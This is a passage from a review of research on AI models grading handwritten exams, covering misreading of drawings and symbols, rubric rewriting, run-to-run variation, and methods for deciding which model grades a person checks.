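DiploMat is also the only one of these experiments to include models from late 2026. GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5 still made more corrections than misreading would explain. The test with identical digits didn't include them or GPT-6.1 Sol, so it isn't known whether these three models also read the digit correctly when asked for it alone.

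### Judging correctness with a description

Lucy and colleagues also tested whether descriptions help models judge correctness. They excluded 262 images whose descriptions had led to questions about correctness, then added the teacher's description of each remaining image to the prompt. Accuracy on questions about correctness and errors improved, but it was still lower than the models' accuracy on other kinds of question when they had no description. The models had trouble deciding what was wrong even with an accurate description of the work.

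Models also improved nearly as much when they first wrote their own descriptions as they did with the teachers' descriptions. A model's own description can't add anything the model hadn't already read from the drawing, so part of the benefit must come from putting the drawing into words before judging it. *Seeing the Big Picture* didn't test this, so its gains may overstate how much the models had failed to read from the drawings.

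Some models scored close to 50% on yes-or-no questions, such as whether a student had put the decimal point in the right place, even though answering these seems easier than explaining an error. A model that always assumed the student was right would have scored 59%, because the student had done the relevant part correctly in 59% of the 2,274 questions.

On these questions, some models overlooked errors and others reported errors that weren't there. Models from the same company sometimes differed in this way. This is evidence against the idea that models generally assume students are right. A model may describe correct content that isn't in a drawing, yet report too many errors when asked whether the drawing is correct.

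### From a misread symbol to a wrong grade

*EDU-CIRCUIT-HW* measures how misreading affects grades by changing the transcriber while keeping the grader the same. It uses homework from 29 students in a university electrical circuits course. For 513 solutions, experts corrected a model's transcript line by line, including its descriptions of circuit diagrams. GPT-5.1 then graded the corrected transcripts and six models' transcripts of the same pages.

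Experts set the reference grades by deducting points for missing steps and for wrong equations, methods, units and calculations. The table shows how often GPT-5.1 agreed with the experts on whether a solution contained a mistake, and how often it made exactly the same deductions.

| Transcriber | Solutions with a reading error | Agreement on whether there was a mistake | Same deductions |
|---|---|---|---|
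| Human experts | – | 89.5% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 37.6% | 87.9% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5% | 85.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 61.7% | 80.9% | 65.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.5% | 77.8% | 62.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 77.6% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 85.4% | 75.1% | 56.9% |

When GPT-5.1 graded from its own transcripts, its deductions differed from the experts' on 195 solutions. That number fell by about a third, to 131, when it graded from expert transcripts, and to 132 when it used transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best reader. More than a third of Gemini's transcripts contained an error, but replacing them with the experts' versions led to only one more exact match. Nearly all the disagreement about deductions that remained with Gemini's transcripts therefore came from judging the work.

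Gemini may have had a small advantage because the experts started from transcripts by an older Gemini model. An expert's description of a circuit diagram can also leave something out, so "perfect reading" here means having a perfect transcript, which is not quite the same as seeing the page.

Exact agreement can make a grader look better than it is, because most of the solutions are correct. The dataset labels 72% of the 513 solutions as correct. If those solutions lost no points, a grader who never deducted anything would match the experts' deductions 72% of the time. GPT-5.1 did barely better than that with perfect transcripts, and worse with transcripts from five of the six models. A graduate teaching assistant who graded the handwritten pages made the same deductions as the experts on 81% of solutions. The teaching assistant agreed with the experts about whether there was any mistake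 on 84% of solutions, a lower rate than GPT-5.1 achieved with expert transcripts.

Between 8% and 20% of reading errors changed the grade, depending on the transcriber. Misread symbols, such as −15 read as −5, were the most likely to change it, and about a fifth of them did. For misread diagrams, the share was often below 10%. The researchers take this as a sign that the grading relied more on matching symbols than on understanding diagrams. Another reason may be that the rubric mainly rewarded equations and calculations, so a mistake in describing the circuit often didn't affect any criterion. Misreading a diagram would affect grades much more if the diagram were itself the answer.

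In this course, reading errors mostly led to undeserved deductions, whereas a model that corrects a student's mistake gives undeserved credit. To catch reading errors, the researchers added a second check of only the solutions that had lost points, with uncertain ones sent to a teaching assistant. On 821 other solutions, this check raised exact agreement on deductions from 69.9% to 74.4% with Gemini 2.5 Pro's transcripts and from 66.9% to 75.8% with GPT-5.1's.

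Some of that improvement came from the human assistant, who graded 3.3% of the solutions in the Gemini version. This could account for up to 3.3 of the 4.5 percentage points gained. The second pass skipped every solution that had received full marks, so it couldn't find a mistake that the transcript had hidden.

### Perfect and imperfect physics solutions

In *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (2026), researchers at University College London wrote perfect and imperfect solutions by hand, building common student misconceptions into the imperfect ones. In early trials, models graded images of the pages better than text extracted by conversion tools such as Mathpix, especially when a solution included force diagrams. The study gives no numerical results for those trials.

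DeepSeek-V3.2 provides an indirect comparison because it couldn't take images and worked from converted text. On typed solutions, its average error was 9.5%, close to ChatGPT-5.1's 9.2% and better than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 12.6%. On handwritten work it made large errors, even on perfect solutions, while the models that received page images made almost none. DeepSeek could evidently grade physics, so the conversion to text probably caused much of the error on handwritten work, although the typed and handwritten tests used different solutions.

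The researchers concluded that the main difficulty is partial credit, not handwriting, because the other models graded perfect solutions almost perfectly. But a model could also do this without reading carefully if it gave full marks to anything that looked complete, and the models did tend to be slightly generous on imperfect solutions. The researchers also wrote the pages themselves, and these were probably easier to read than a student's exam.

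Two examples show when judgement became difficult. In a question about an electric field, the solution used 0.16 m instead of 0.15 m for the distance between two plates. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a small slip, accepted the later work based on it and gave four marks out of five. The human marker gave one, because the wrong distance affected everything that followed. The researchers acknowledge that another person might have marked it differently. In a relativity question, the solution left out a required step. Every model gave it 7 out of 13, with the same marks for each part.

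Models that were better at solving the questions also graded imperfect work more accurately. Grading error had a correlation of −0.50 with scores on diagram questions and −0.68 with scores on text questions. The researchers conclude that reasoning limits grading more than perception does, but they tested only four or five models. With five models and no real relationship, a correlation at least as strong as −0.68 would appear about one time in five. The difference between the two correlations is therefore almost no evidence about whether reasoning or perception matters more.

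### Which cause matters for which format

Poor perception probably harms grading most on drawings and graphs. Descriptions improved the grading of drawings, and cleaner images made the drawings easier to describe. Messy ink is only part of the problem, since GPT-5 judged paper sketches about as well as digital ones in SketchJudge. Working out how lines, labels and positions relate to each other seems to be harder. GPT-6 Astra, a late-2026 model, still had this problem, overlooking the broken curve in the distorted velocity graph until the researchers pointed it out.

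Models also grade formulas less reliably when they struggle to read the page. Levine and colleagues traced most of Gemini 3 Flash's errors on handwritten derivations to reading, whereas the London researchers attributed errors to judgement. These findings are compatible because the studies differed in both the handwriting and the grading task. Levine and colleagues used students' own photographs, some of them blurred, and the models only had to decide which rubric items applied. The solutions in the London study were probably neater, and the models had to decide how many marks a flawed solution deserved.

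A bias toward reading answers as correct does the most harm with numbers and symbolic expressions, because the surrounding working often points to a single right value and changing one character can turn a wrong answer into a right one. The evidence for this bias is strong, but it is uncommon in the best models, so ordinary misreading and poor judgement probably cause more wrong grades. The bias may also affect how models grade drawings, though the DrawEduMath results can't show how much. It probably affects prose less when a question has many acceptable answers, because there is no single obvious wording for the model to fill in.

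Weak judgement matters most for explanations, derivations and other work that earns partial credit. Models made mistakes grading typed essays and short answers, even without handwriting to read, and GPT-5.1 made many wrong deductions when grading perfect transcripts of circuit problems. Ticked boxes and one-word answers need much less judgement, so misreading the page is probably the main risk, but none of these experiments tested these formats separately.

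This could help explain why the ranking of formats differed between the chemistry and physics exams. A model that reads poorly grades graphs and drawings least reliably. As reading improves, more of the remaining errors come from judgement, and written reasoning becomes the format graded less reliably. That fits o4-mini's failure on the chemistry graph and GPT-5.5's generous marks for conceptual writing in physics. The circuit solutions show the same shift with the grader held constant. Reading errors caused about a third of the disagreements over deductions when GPT-5.1 transcribed the solutions, and almost none when Gemini 3 Pro Preview transcribed them.

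## Experiments on rubrics, procedure and repeated runs

An instructor can rewrite the rubric, choose what input the model gets and have it grade the same answer several times, but can't change how well the model reads or judges. Rewriting a vague rubric can help a lot, mostly by stopping the model from giving credit too easily. Grading repeatedly seems to help much less, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

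### Rewriting a vague rubric

The quantum mechanics exam that Pathak and colleagues used had a three-mark question on Grover's algorithm, which searches with a quantum computer. Students had to draw the computer's state as an arrow in a plane, with one axis for the item being searched for and the other for all the remaining items. Each step of the algorithm, G, rotates the arrow by 2θ. It applies an operation O, which marks the right item by flipping a sign, and then an operation D, which reflects the arrow.

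| Original rubric | Marks | Revised rubric | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagram with all symbols explained | 1 | Labels both axes | 0.5 |
| Detailed mathematical description of G | 2 | Shows the rotation by 2θ | 0.5 |
| Incomplete answers | Grader decides | Defines the state for the remaining items | 0.5 |
| | | Gives the effect of O | 0.5 |
| | | Gives the effect of G | 1 |

One student drew a circuit instead of the rotation and described the algorithm in words. GPT-5.5 gave this answer 2 marks with the original rubric and 0.5, the official mark, with the revised one. Across all 40 answers, the mean absolute difference fell from 1.1 to 0.4 marks. Exact agreement rose from 15% to 45%, and agreement to within half a mark rose from 35% to 80%.

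The examiners had set the official marks using the original rubric. They evidently shared an idea of what a good answer needed, and the revised rubric probably made that idea explicit.

In another question, selection-camp students had to draw a thermodynamic cycle on a graph of temperature against entropy. The original rubric gave half a mark for the correct shape but didn't specify how the lines should curve. When a gas with constant heat capacity C is heated at constant pressure, the slope of the line is T/C, so the line gets steeper as the temperature T rises. GPT-5.5 often accepted lines that bent the wrong way, although it had the correct drawing in the model solution. The revised rubric described each line's shape and direction and the order of the temperatures. GPT-5.5 then stopped giving the half mark to the wrongly curved drawings that the researchers had identified. The researchers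 give no figures on whether it also began rejecting correct drawings.

### Would the grades have improved anyway?

Pathak and colleagues also rewrote the rubric for the national exam's eight-mark thermodynamics question, on which students had to justify their verdicts. The new version limited credit for unsupported conclusions. The mean absolute difference from the official grades fell from 38% to 17% of the maximum mark, but this test covered only 72 answers, which the researchers had chosen because the first grades were far off.

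A group chosen this way tends to improve even if the rubric stays the same. Suppose a model badly misgrades a random 20% of answers each time it grades an exam. If it regrades only those answers, it will get about 80% of them right, although it is no better at grading. If it makes the same mistakes every time, none of those grades will improve. Regrading the 72 answers with the old rubric would have shown how much of the gain came from the new wording.

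The full second round avoids this problem because GPT-5.5 regraded all 7,058 answers. Exact agreement rose from 63% to 70%, and the share of answers with a gap of more than one mark fell from 13% to 7%. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain an improvement across so many answers.

The published figures also show how the errors changed. If A is the mean absolute difference and B is the signed bias, the average excess credit is (A + B) / 2 and the average missing credit is (A − B) / 2. The table gives both as percentages of the maximum mark.

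| Question type | Excess credit, round 1 | Excess credit, round 2 | Missing credit, round 1 | Missing credit, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual writing | 15.0 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Derivations | 8.1 | 5.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Numerical | 7.9 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.4 |
| Diagrams | 7.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.6 |
| Data and graphs | 6.3 | 5.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

The model gave less undeserved credit on every type of question. Grading of conceptual writing improved most overall, but the model also withheld about twice as much deserved credit there as before. The amount of deserved credit it withheld fell only on diagrams and on data and graphs. The second round's page-by-page instructions may have helped it find students' work on these questions.

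The three rewritten rubrics covered only 3.6% of the marks, and none was for a mainly numerical or experimental question. The gains on those questions must therefore have come from the other changes, which also included stricter checks that the model awarded only permitted scores. For conceptual writing, the rewritten thermodynamics rubric probably mattered more. If the 72 answers improved as much in the second round as in the separate test, they account for about 2.1 percentage points of the 5.9-point drop in average error.

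Because the revisions drew on the same scripts, Pathak and colleagues recommend confirming the gains on an exam they haven't used. *RubricWorld* (2026) describes a method that includes such a check. The method proposes changes to a rubric while the grading model stays fixed, and counts the errors each change corrects and introduces. It keeps a change only if it also passes a test on separate answers that people have scored.

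More detailed rubrics don't always improve grading. According to *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), Huynh and colleagues found that grading each criterion in a separate request tended to improve models' agreement with people, while more complex rubrics reduced it. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025) cites a finding that removing some rubric items that work for human graders can improve a model's scoring. *Agreement Without Alignment* itself mainly found that clarifying rubrics without human grades made models agree more with each other but not with people, since a clear rubric can still describe a different standard from the examiners'.

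### Giving the model a reference solution

Perš and colleagues tested how much a reference solution helps in grading handwritten engineering answers. They developed their grading system on one course, then tried it unchanged on a quiz from another. The quiz had three questions about voltage dividers and batteries, one of which asked for a circuit sketch. Judging by the published percentages, 18 students took the quiz.

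In the full system, a model first turned the lecturer's handwritten solution into text. The researchers compared this with giving the grader an image of the solution and with giving it no solution. The table shows averages over three runs, in points out of 100.

| Reference solution | Mean absolute difference, GPT-5.2 | Bias, GPT-5.2 | Mean absolute difference, Gemini 3 Pro | Bias, Gemini 3 Pro |
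|---|---|---|---|---|
| As text | 7.8 | +0.2 | 7.9 | +0.3 |
| As an image | 8.1 | +4.0 | 8.3 | +7.5 |
| None | 10.2 | +6.4 | 8.6 | +8.0 |

Removing the reference text made both models give too much credit, but it hardly changed the size of Gemini's errors. With the text, the total excess credit Gemini gave roughly equalled the total it wrongly withheld. Without it, nearly all of Gemini's errors favoured the student. An instructor could estimate such a bias by grading a few papers by hand and then subtract it, though the remaining errors would still differ between students.

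The text may have worked better than the image partly because a stronger model, GPT-5.2-pro, wrote it. The image version lacked both the text format and that model's reading of the solution.

The researchers also tried a minimal prompt that specified little more than the output format. Both models made larger errors and gave far too many marks. This version also left out the reference solution, the grading rules and the model that merges separate gradings, so it doesn't show how much the prompt itself matters. The quiz mixed written explanations, formulas and a sketch, but the results cover only the total score, so they don't show which format benefited most from the reference solution.

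### Cropping the page

Small models that a school can run on its own computers may have trouble finding an answer on a crowded page. In *Bounding Boxes to Improve Small Language Model Performance on Vision-Based Grading Tasks*, McGinness (2026) gave eight open models 126 handwritten answers from the 2025 Australian Physics Olympiad to grade. Students had to name the force that speeds up and slows down a person walking on flat ground (friction). The models received either a full two-page scan or only the area around the answer.

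| Model | Full pages | Cropped |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 47% | 56% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65% | 74% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 90% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 51% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 92% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 83% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 94% | 94% |

With prompts for an immediate verdict, cropping raised average accuracy from 73% to 84% and cut computation by more than half. The largest model gained nothing and its 7B version gained little, so a model's size is a poor guide to whether it needs cropping.

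Asking the models to think step by step had inconsistent effects. On full pages, it raised Mistral from 51% to 80% but lowered Qwen 7B from 92% to 65%. McGinness concludes that most models didn't benefit significantly, although Gemma 27B and Llama 4 Scout also gained 11 or 12 percentage points on full pages.

Recognising the word "friction" takes almost no judgement, so the experiment mainly tests whether a model can find and read an answer. Cropping wouldn't fix a rubric that accepts the wrong curve, and it could remove working that a student continued elsewhere. Cropping suits short answers in fixed places better than long derivations.

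### Examples and fine-tuning

Showing a model graded examples of what a marker expects has often made its grading worse. In Tang and colleagues' 2026 study, a full-credit example made GPT-4o less reliable on partly correct physics answers. Instructors gave one such answer an average of 6.75 out of 20, while GPT-4o gave it 7.5 without the example and 13.25 with it. GPT-4o's four grades with the example varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points, even at the least random of the four settings the researchers tried.

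Examples also lowered agreement for the small open models in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*. The researchers used 485 university exam answers, which the course examiner had scored on separate criteria. Fine-tuning changed the models much more than examples did. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, here on 1,483 of the examiner's marks. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa on 291 other marks.

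| Model | Instructions only | With examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| InternVL3 8B | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

Examples may be more useful for typed work, since Huynh and colleagues found that representative ones tended to help with essays. The number of examples here was also limited because a prompt could hold only three page images for two of the models and one for InternVL3.

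Fine-tuning helped most with prose. Combining the published results by subject gives the following mean absolute differences for Qwen, in marks.

| Kind of answer | Marks compared | Instructions only | Fine-tuned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 122 | 0.67 | 0.35 | 48% |
| Text with tables, equations or diagrams | 149 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 32% |
| Text with program code | 20 | 1.73 | 1.62 | 6% |

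The prose answers came from several subjects, but all the answers with code came from a single question, so the last row is weak evidence about code in general. Diagrams were optional in one of the subjects in the middle row.

Two other teachers graded the same 291 criteria. Their kappas with the course examiner were 0.56 and 0.50, well below the fine-tuned Qwen's 0.73. This gap doesn't show that the model grades better than the teachers, because it was trained on the examiner's own marks, which would reflect any personal grading habits, while the teachers had only the rubric and a reference answer. The model was also tested on answers to questions that appeared in its training data, so the result doesn't show that it could grade a new exam without more marks from the examiner.

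### How much grades change between runs

A model can give the same answer different grades because its output is partly random. Cvengros and Kortemeyer ran o4-mini five times on their chemistry exam, and Schaus and Ronval ran Gemini 3.8 Flash four times on the Belgian geometry test.

| Measure for total scores | Chemistry, o4-mini (2025) | Geometry, Gemini 3.8 Flash (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Intraclass correlation, single run | 0.967 | 0.991 |
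| Average gap between two runs | 2.17 of 60 points (3.6%) | 0.58 of 40 points (1.4%) |
| Standard deviation of the gap | 2.7 points (4.5%) | 1.1 points (2.9%) |

On the chemistry exam, a student's total typically varied by s = 1.92 points around its average over many runs. The gap between two runs contains the random errors of both, so its standard deviation is √2 × s. About 95% of gaps should therefore be smaller than

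1.96 × √2 × 1.92 = 5.3 points

This is almost 9% of the exam. On single parts, the intraclass correlation was only 0.836 and the corresponding limit was 0.68 points, which is large when many answers earn credit in steps of 0.25 points.

The geometry grades were steadier, with a small average difference between runs, but some scripts' totals changed more. Two runs gave the same total 67.5% of the time. When the totals differed, the average difference was about 1.8 points. Across all four runs, 30 of the 435 scripts varied by more than 3 points, and 23 passed in some runs but failed in others. The average score of those 23 was 19.88, just below the pass mark of 20.

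Gemini may have been steadier because it is newer, because it saw one question at a time, or because it gave yes-or-no verdicts instead of partial scores. The results from the two exams can't show which of these mattered. The geometry results suggest that answer format matters. Two criteria for a written proof got the same verdict in all four runs on only 88% and 92% of scripts, while agreement on criteria for equations, coordinates and exact values usually exceeded 96%.

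Marks can change often between runs and still have a high intraclass correlation if the changes are small. The three fine-tuned models above had correlations between 0.79 and 0.87 over five runs, yet between 50% and 64% of their marks changed at least once. Qwen was the most accurate of the three but had the lowest correlation. Setting a model to always choose its most likely next word removes this randomness but doesn't make its grades more likely to be right.

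### What averaging can fix

A model's error on an answer has a part that stays the same in every run, b, and a random part with variance σ². If the random parts are independent, the expected squared error of the average of k runs is

b² + σ²/k

Averaging repeated runs reduces only the random variation between them, not the errors the model makes every time. If a rubric doesn't mention curvature and the model always accepts a curve that bends the wrong way, the average of a hundred runs will still include the undeserved half mark.

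On the geometry test, most of the disagreement with human graders persisted across runs. Gemini's root-mean-square difference from the official scores was 2.49 points in the main run, or about 6.2 when squared, while the variance between runs was only about 0.65. Averaging even an unlimited number of runs would therefore reduce the difference only to about 2.36 points. The mean absolute difference was 1.88 to 2.01 points for single runs and 1.87 for the average of all four. Some of the remaining difference comes from mistakes in the official scores, which regrading by the model can't fix.

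Averaging could help more on the chemistry exam, where o4-mini's scores varied more between runs. Cvengros and Kortemeyer calculate that averaging five runs would lower the 95% limit for totals from 5.33 to 2.39 points. But that limit measures agreement between five-run averages, not agreement with the teaching assistants. On single parts, o4-mini's scores differed from the assistants' on 36% of answers and by 0.21 points on average over all answers. The mean squared difference must then be at least 0.21² / 0.36, or about 0.12. The variance between runs was 0.25², or about 0.06, so averaging any number of runs would leave at least roughly half of the squared error.

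Majority voting on a yes-or-no criterion has the same limitation. If a model is wrong about an answer in 10% of runs, the majority of three independent runs is wrong 2.8% of the time. If it is wrong in 60% of runs, the majority is wrong 64.8% of the time, so voting makes a wrong grade more likely.

Combining several gradings also doesn't rule out a rare large mistake. Perš and colleagues' system merges three gradings of each paper, and they ran the whole system three times with Gemini 3 Pro. The second run had a mean absolute difference of 9.8 points, compared with 7.1 and 6.7 in the others. The standard deviation of its absolute differences was 15.1, compared with between 5 and 6, and its bias was negative. In a class of 18, a single paper graded about 70 points too low would produce all three changes.

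## Deciding which grades a person must check

Running a model repeatedly doesn't remove the mistakes it makes every time, so a person has to find and correct those. If people checked every grade, though, the model would save them little work. Under deferral, the model grades every answer and people take over only the doubtful grades. Coverage is the share of grades left to the model.

### Coverage and error

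If c is the coverage, e is the error rate among the grades that stand unchecked, and h is the error rate of the people who grade the rest, then

overall error rate = c × e + (1 − c) × h

Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 grades wrong, and people regrade 200 of the answers with an error rate of 2%. If they pick the 200 at random, they will find about 20 of the model's errors. The error rate among the other 800 grades, e, will stay at 10%, and the overall error rate will be 8.4%. If they use a warning sign to pick the 200 and find 60 of the errors, e falls to 40 / 800, or 5%, and the overall rate falls to 4.4%. A warning sign is useful only if the answers it flags contain more errors than a random selection of the same size.

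### Leaving drawings and graphs to people

The simplest rule is to choose by answer format. Cvengros and Kortemeyer tried having people grade the drawings and graphs on their chemistry exam, because earlier studies had found that models often read handwriting well but misinterpret diagrams. They judge that this significantly improved reliability, based on how well the total scores matched.

The effect on single grades was small. Going by the published results for each format, the drawing and the graph accounted for only about 7% of o4-mini's disagreements with the teaching assistants. If people grade both, o4-mini still grades 96% of the answers, and its exact agreement on those rises from 64% to 65%. If people also grade the four parts that combined formats, o4-mini grades 87% of the answers, with 68% agreement. Numerical answers accounted for 38% of the disagreements, simply because the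 exam had so many of them.

A rule based on format also has to suit the model. For o4-mini, graphs were an obvious format to check. But on the physics exams, GPT-5.5's errors relative to the maximum mark were smallest on data and graphs, so the same rule could send people some of the grades that least needed checking.

### Accepting only high scores

Cvengros and Kortemeyer also tried accepting a grade only if the model had given at least a certain share of the points, because models had marked right answers wrong more often than wrong answers right, which makes a low score more suspect than a high one. The table's last two columns show the error rates multiplied by the coverage, which indicates how many errors remain in the exam as a whole.

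| Score needed | Coverage | Under-awarded, of accepted | Over-awarded, of accepted | Under-awarded, of all answers | Over-awarded, of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 24% | 14% | 24% | 14% |
| Half credit | 47% | 11% | 25% | 5% | 12% |
| 70% credit | 33% | 4% | 23% | 1% | 8% |
| Full credit | 27% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 5% |

A student who gets full credit from the model can't have deserved more, so any error in these grades is in the student's favour. The 0% in the last row therefore follows from the rule and would be the same for a very bad grader. One in five of the accepted full-credit grades was too high, by about 0.6 points on average.

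The rule catches fewer overly generous grades than random selection would. With the half-credit threshold, people regrade 53% of the answers but find only about 16% of the overly generous grades, while a random selection of the same size would catch about 53%. With the full-credit threshold, they regrade 73% of the answers and find about 61% of the overly generous grades.

Cvengros and Kortemeyer suggest choosing a threshold that limits how often the model under-awards by more than a quarter point to a tolerable rate, such as 1% to 5%. This protects students from losing marks through model errors, but it doesn't limit generous grades, which can still hurt other students. At many German-speaking universities, examiners set the pass mark after seeing the score distribution, so undeserved points for some students could raise the pass mark for everyone.

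### Comparing a score with what the student was expected to get

Another filter looks for surprising scores. It uses item response theory, a statistical model that estimates students' abilities and questions' difficulties from the pattern of scores. In the two-parameter version that Cvengros and Kortemeyer used, the expected score of a student on a question part is

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(θ − b)])

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the part's difficulty, and a is how sharply success on the part depends on ability. If s is the share of the points that the grading model gave, the risk of accepting the grade is

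risk = |s − p|

A person checks the grade if the risk is above a chosen limit. Cvengros and Kortemeyer chose 0.5.

A hard part might have a = 1.5 and b = 1. For a weaker student with an ability of −0.5, a(θ − b) is −2.25, so p = 1 / (1 + 9.49), or about 0.10. For a stronger student with an ability of 2, a(θ − b) is 1.5 and p is about 0.82.

| Student | Expected score | Risk if given no credit | Risk if given half credit | Risk if given full credit |
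|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 0.10 | 0.10, accept | 0.40, accept | 0.90, check |
| Stronger | 0.82 | 0.82, check | 0.32, accept | 0.18, accept |

If the weaker student solves the part, the filter treats the full marks as a likely grading error and sends the answer to a person. The student loses nothing if that person judges the answer on its merits, but it is checked only because of the student's other answers. It is worse when the model wrongly gives both students zero, because a person will check the stronger student's answer but nobody will check the weaker student's.

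With a limit of 0.5, the filter also can never flag some grades. No permitted score is more than 0.5 away from an expected score of 0.5, so the filter accepts any grade on a part that a student has an even chance of solving. For the same reason, it accepts every half-credit score, even though models have the most trouble with partial credit.

A real exam would have no human grades to start from, so the filter would have to estimate ability and difficulty from the grading model's own scores. A mistake that the model makes on nearly every answer would then look normal. The next table shows the effect on graphs.

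| Format | Exact agreement, no filter | Coverage, half-credit filter | Exact agreement | Coverage, expected-score filter | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 80% | 78% | 82% | 93% | 81% |
| Short answer | 74% | 61% | 76% | 83% | 73% |
| Multiple choice | 69% | 54% | 57% | 78% | 70% |
| Reaction | 66% | 57% | 70% | 84% | 70% |
| Numerical | 65% | 34% | 66% | 89% | 64% |
| Symbolic | 65% | 57% | 78% | 84% | 69% |
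| Drawing | 56% | 55% | 61% | 78% | 58% |
| Combined formats | 36% | 50% | 41% | 86% | 35% |
| Graphing | 33% | 8% | 60% | 94% | 30% |
| All | 64% | 47% | 65% | 85% | 64% |

The expected-score filter accepted 94% of the graph grades, the highest coverage of any format, even though o4-mini graded graphs worst. The model had given nearly all the graphs low scores, so the question looked very hard and a low score looked like the expected result.

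Neither filter improved exact agreement much overall. On multiple choice, the half-credit filter lowered it, because more than four fifths of the about 1,200 grades it sent to people were already exactly right. Many of these were probably low scores that the students deserved. Cvengros and Kortemeyer report clearer gains for students' total scores. They consider the expected-score filter more efficient than the half-credit filter, but harder to explain to students.

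They also estimate that running the model and having people grade half the answers would cost about $1,225, compared with the roughly $2,250 spent on teaching assistants to grade all 296 exams. This assumes that grading half the answers takes half the time. It also leaves out scanning, which cost $1,400 because senior staff did it. That is more than the estimated saving of $1,025, although many departments already scan their exams for other reasons.

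### Asking the model how sure it is

In the second round of the physics study, GPT-5.5 gave each grade a confidence level and could also flag it for human review. Grades with lower confidence levels were much less accurate.

| Exam | Mean absolute difference, high confidence | Mean absolute difference, medium or low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| National Olympiad exam | 6.0% | 17.0% |
| Selection camp, theory | 5.3% | 27.1% |
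| Selection camp, experiments | 6.9% | 25.6% |
| Quantum mechanics | 9.8% | 28.2% |

Pathak and colleagues, who favor having a person check only selected grades, also counted the large errors. Accepting every grade that had high confidence and no request for review would have covered 1,724 of 1,898 question parts (91%). Of these grades, 87 (5%) differed from the official mark by more than one point.

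The published error rates imply that about 147 parts had a gap that large before any filtering. So the 174 parts left for people contained about 60 of them, or roughly one in three, while a random selection of 174 would have contained about 13. But people would still have missed about 60% of the large errors, because GPT-5.5 had been confident about them. The 5% also excludes errors of a point or less, and therefore every error on parts worth one point or less. Pathak and colleagues conclude that examiners can use the flags to decide what to look at first, but that the flags can't replace their final approval.

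*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three measures of a model's confidence in its grades. It tested seven models with downloadable weights on typed science answers, and each model decided whether an answer met one criterion. The first measure was self-reported confidence, a number from 1 to 10 that the model gave with its verdict. The second was agreement between runs. The model graded the answer five times, and its confidence was the share of runs that gave the majority verdict. The third was token probability, the probability that the model had assigned to the "yes" or "no" in its verdict.

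They judged the signals mainly by expected calibration error, which measures whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. It sorts the N grades into ten bands by confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = sum of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The table gives averages for the four largest models, and n is the number of grades in a band. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right grade has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. The last three columns show the share of grades that a teacher could accept while keeping the error rate among the accepted grades within 10%.

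| Signal | ECE | AUC | Coverage, long chemistry answers | Coverage, short science answers | Coverage, short answers on circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported confidence | 0.142 | 0.61–0.64 | 3.8% | 31.0% | 16.6% |
| Agreement of five runs | 0.221 | 0.54–0.56 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Token probability | 0.242 | 0.62–0.66 | 0.0% | 19.8% | 1.2% |

Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend self-reported confidence because it had the lowest calibration error in every comparison. But calibration matters less for deferral than whether wrong grades have lower confidence than right ones. A model that is always 75% confident and right 75% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which grades to check. Token probability had a slightly higher AUC than self-reported confidence on two of the three sets of answers, although self-reported confidence gave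 higher coverage on all three.

Agreement between runs did badly because all five runs gave the same verdict on 89.5% of answers, so even the strictest threshold accepts that many. If a model is right on 75% of answers, at most 84% (75 / 89.5) of its unanimous verdicts can be right, even if every split vote is wrong. No threshold could then bring the error rate down to 10%. *SCOPE* (2026) found a similar weakness when language models compared pairs of answers that weren't student work. In five of six tests, agreement between votes was no better than chance at separating right verdicts from wrong ones.

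Coverage was low partly because the four large models were wrong on roughly a quarter of the answers. A model that was wrong on only 8% would meet the 10% limit without any checking. With a stricter limit of 5%, even the highest coverage was only 19.5%, for Llama 3.3 70B on short science answers.

The models' confidence scores were also usually high, with 86% above 0.8 across self-reported confidence and token probability. A teacher who chose 0.5 as a natural cutoff would check almost no grades, so setting a useful threshold requires some answers that people have already graded.

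### Looking for disagreement between models

If one model keeps repeating a mistake, a different model may expose it. Korthals, Akrong and colleagues tested this in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (2026), using answers from a programming course for psychology students in Amsterdam. The 46 students had answered 130 questions with code or short texts, and each answer was scored from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25.

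Three small OpenAI models each graded every answer 20 times. A model's most common score for an answer became the grade, and the share of runs that gave that score became the certainty. The researchers also pooled the three models' scores to form an ensemble. They used the first assignment to choose a certainty threshold of 0.7, then applied it to the other four. When certainty was below the threshold, they replaced the grade with one from a randomly chosen human grader, who had scored the answer independently.

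| Grader | Right after human checks (estimate) | Human grading time saved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78% | 42–59% |
| GPT-5 nano | 87% | 40–80% |
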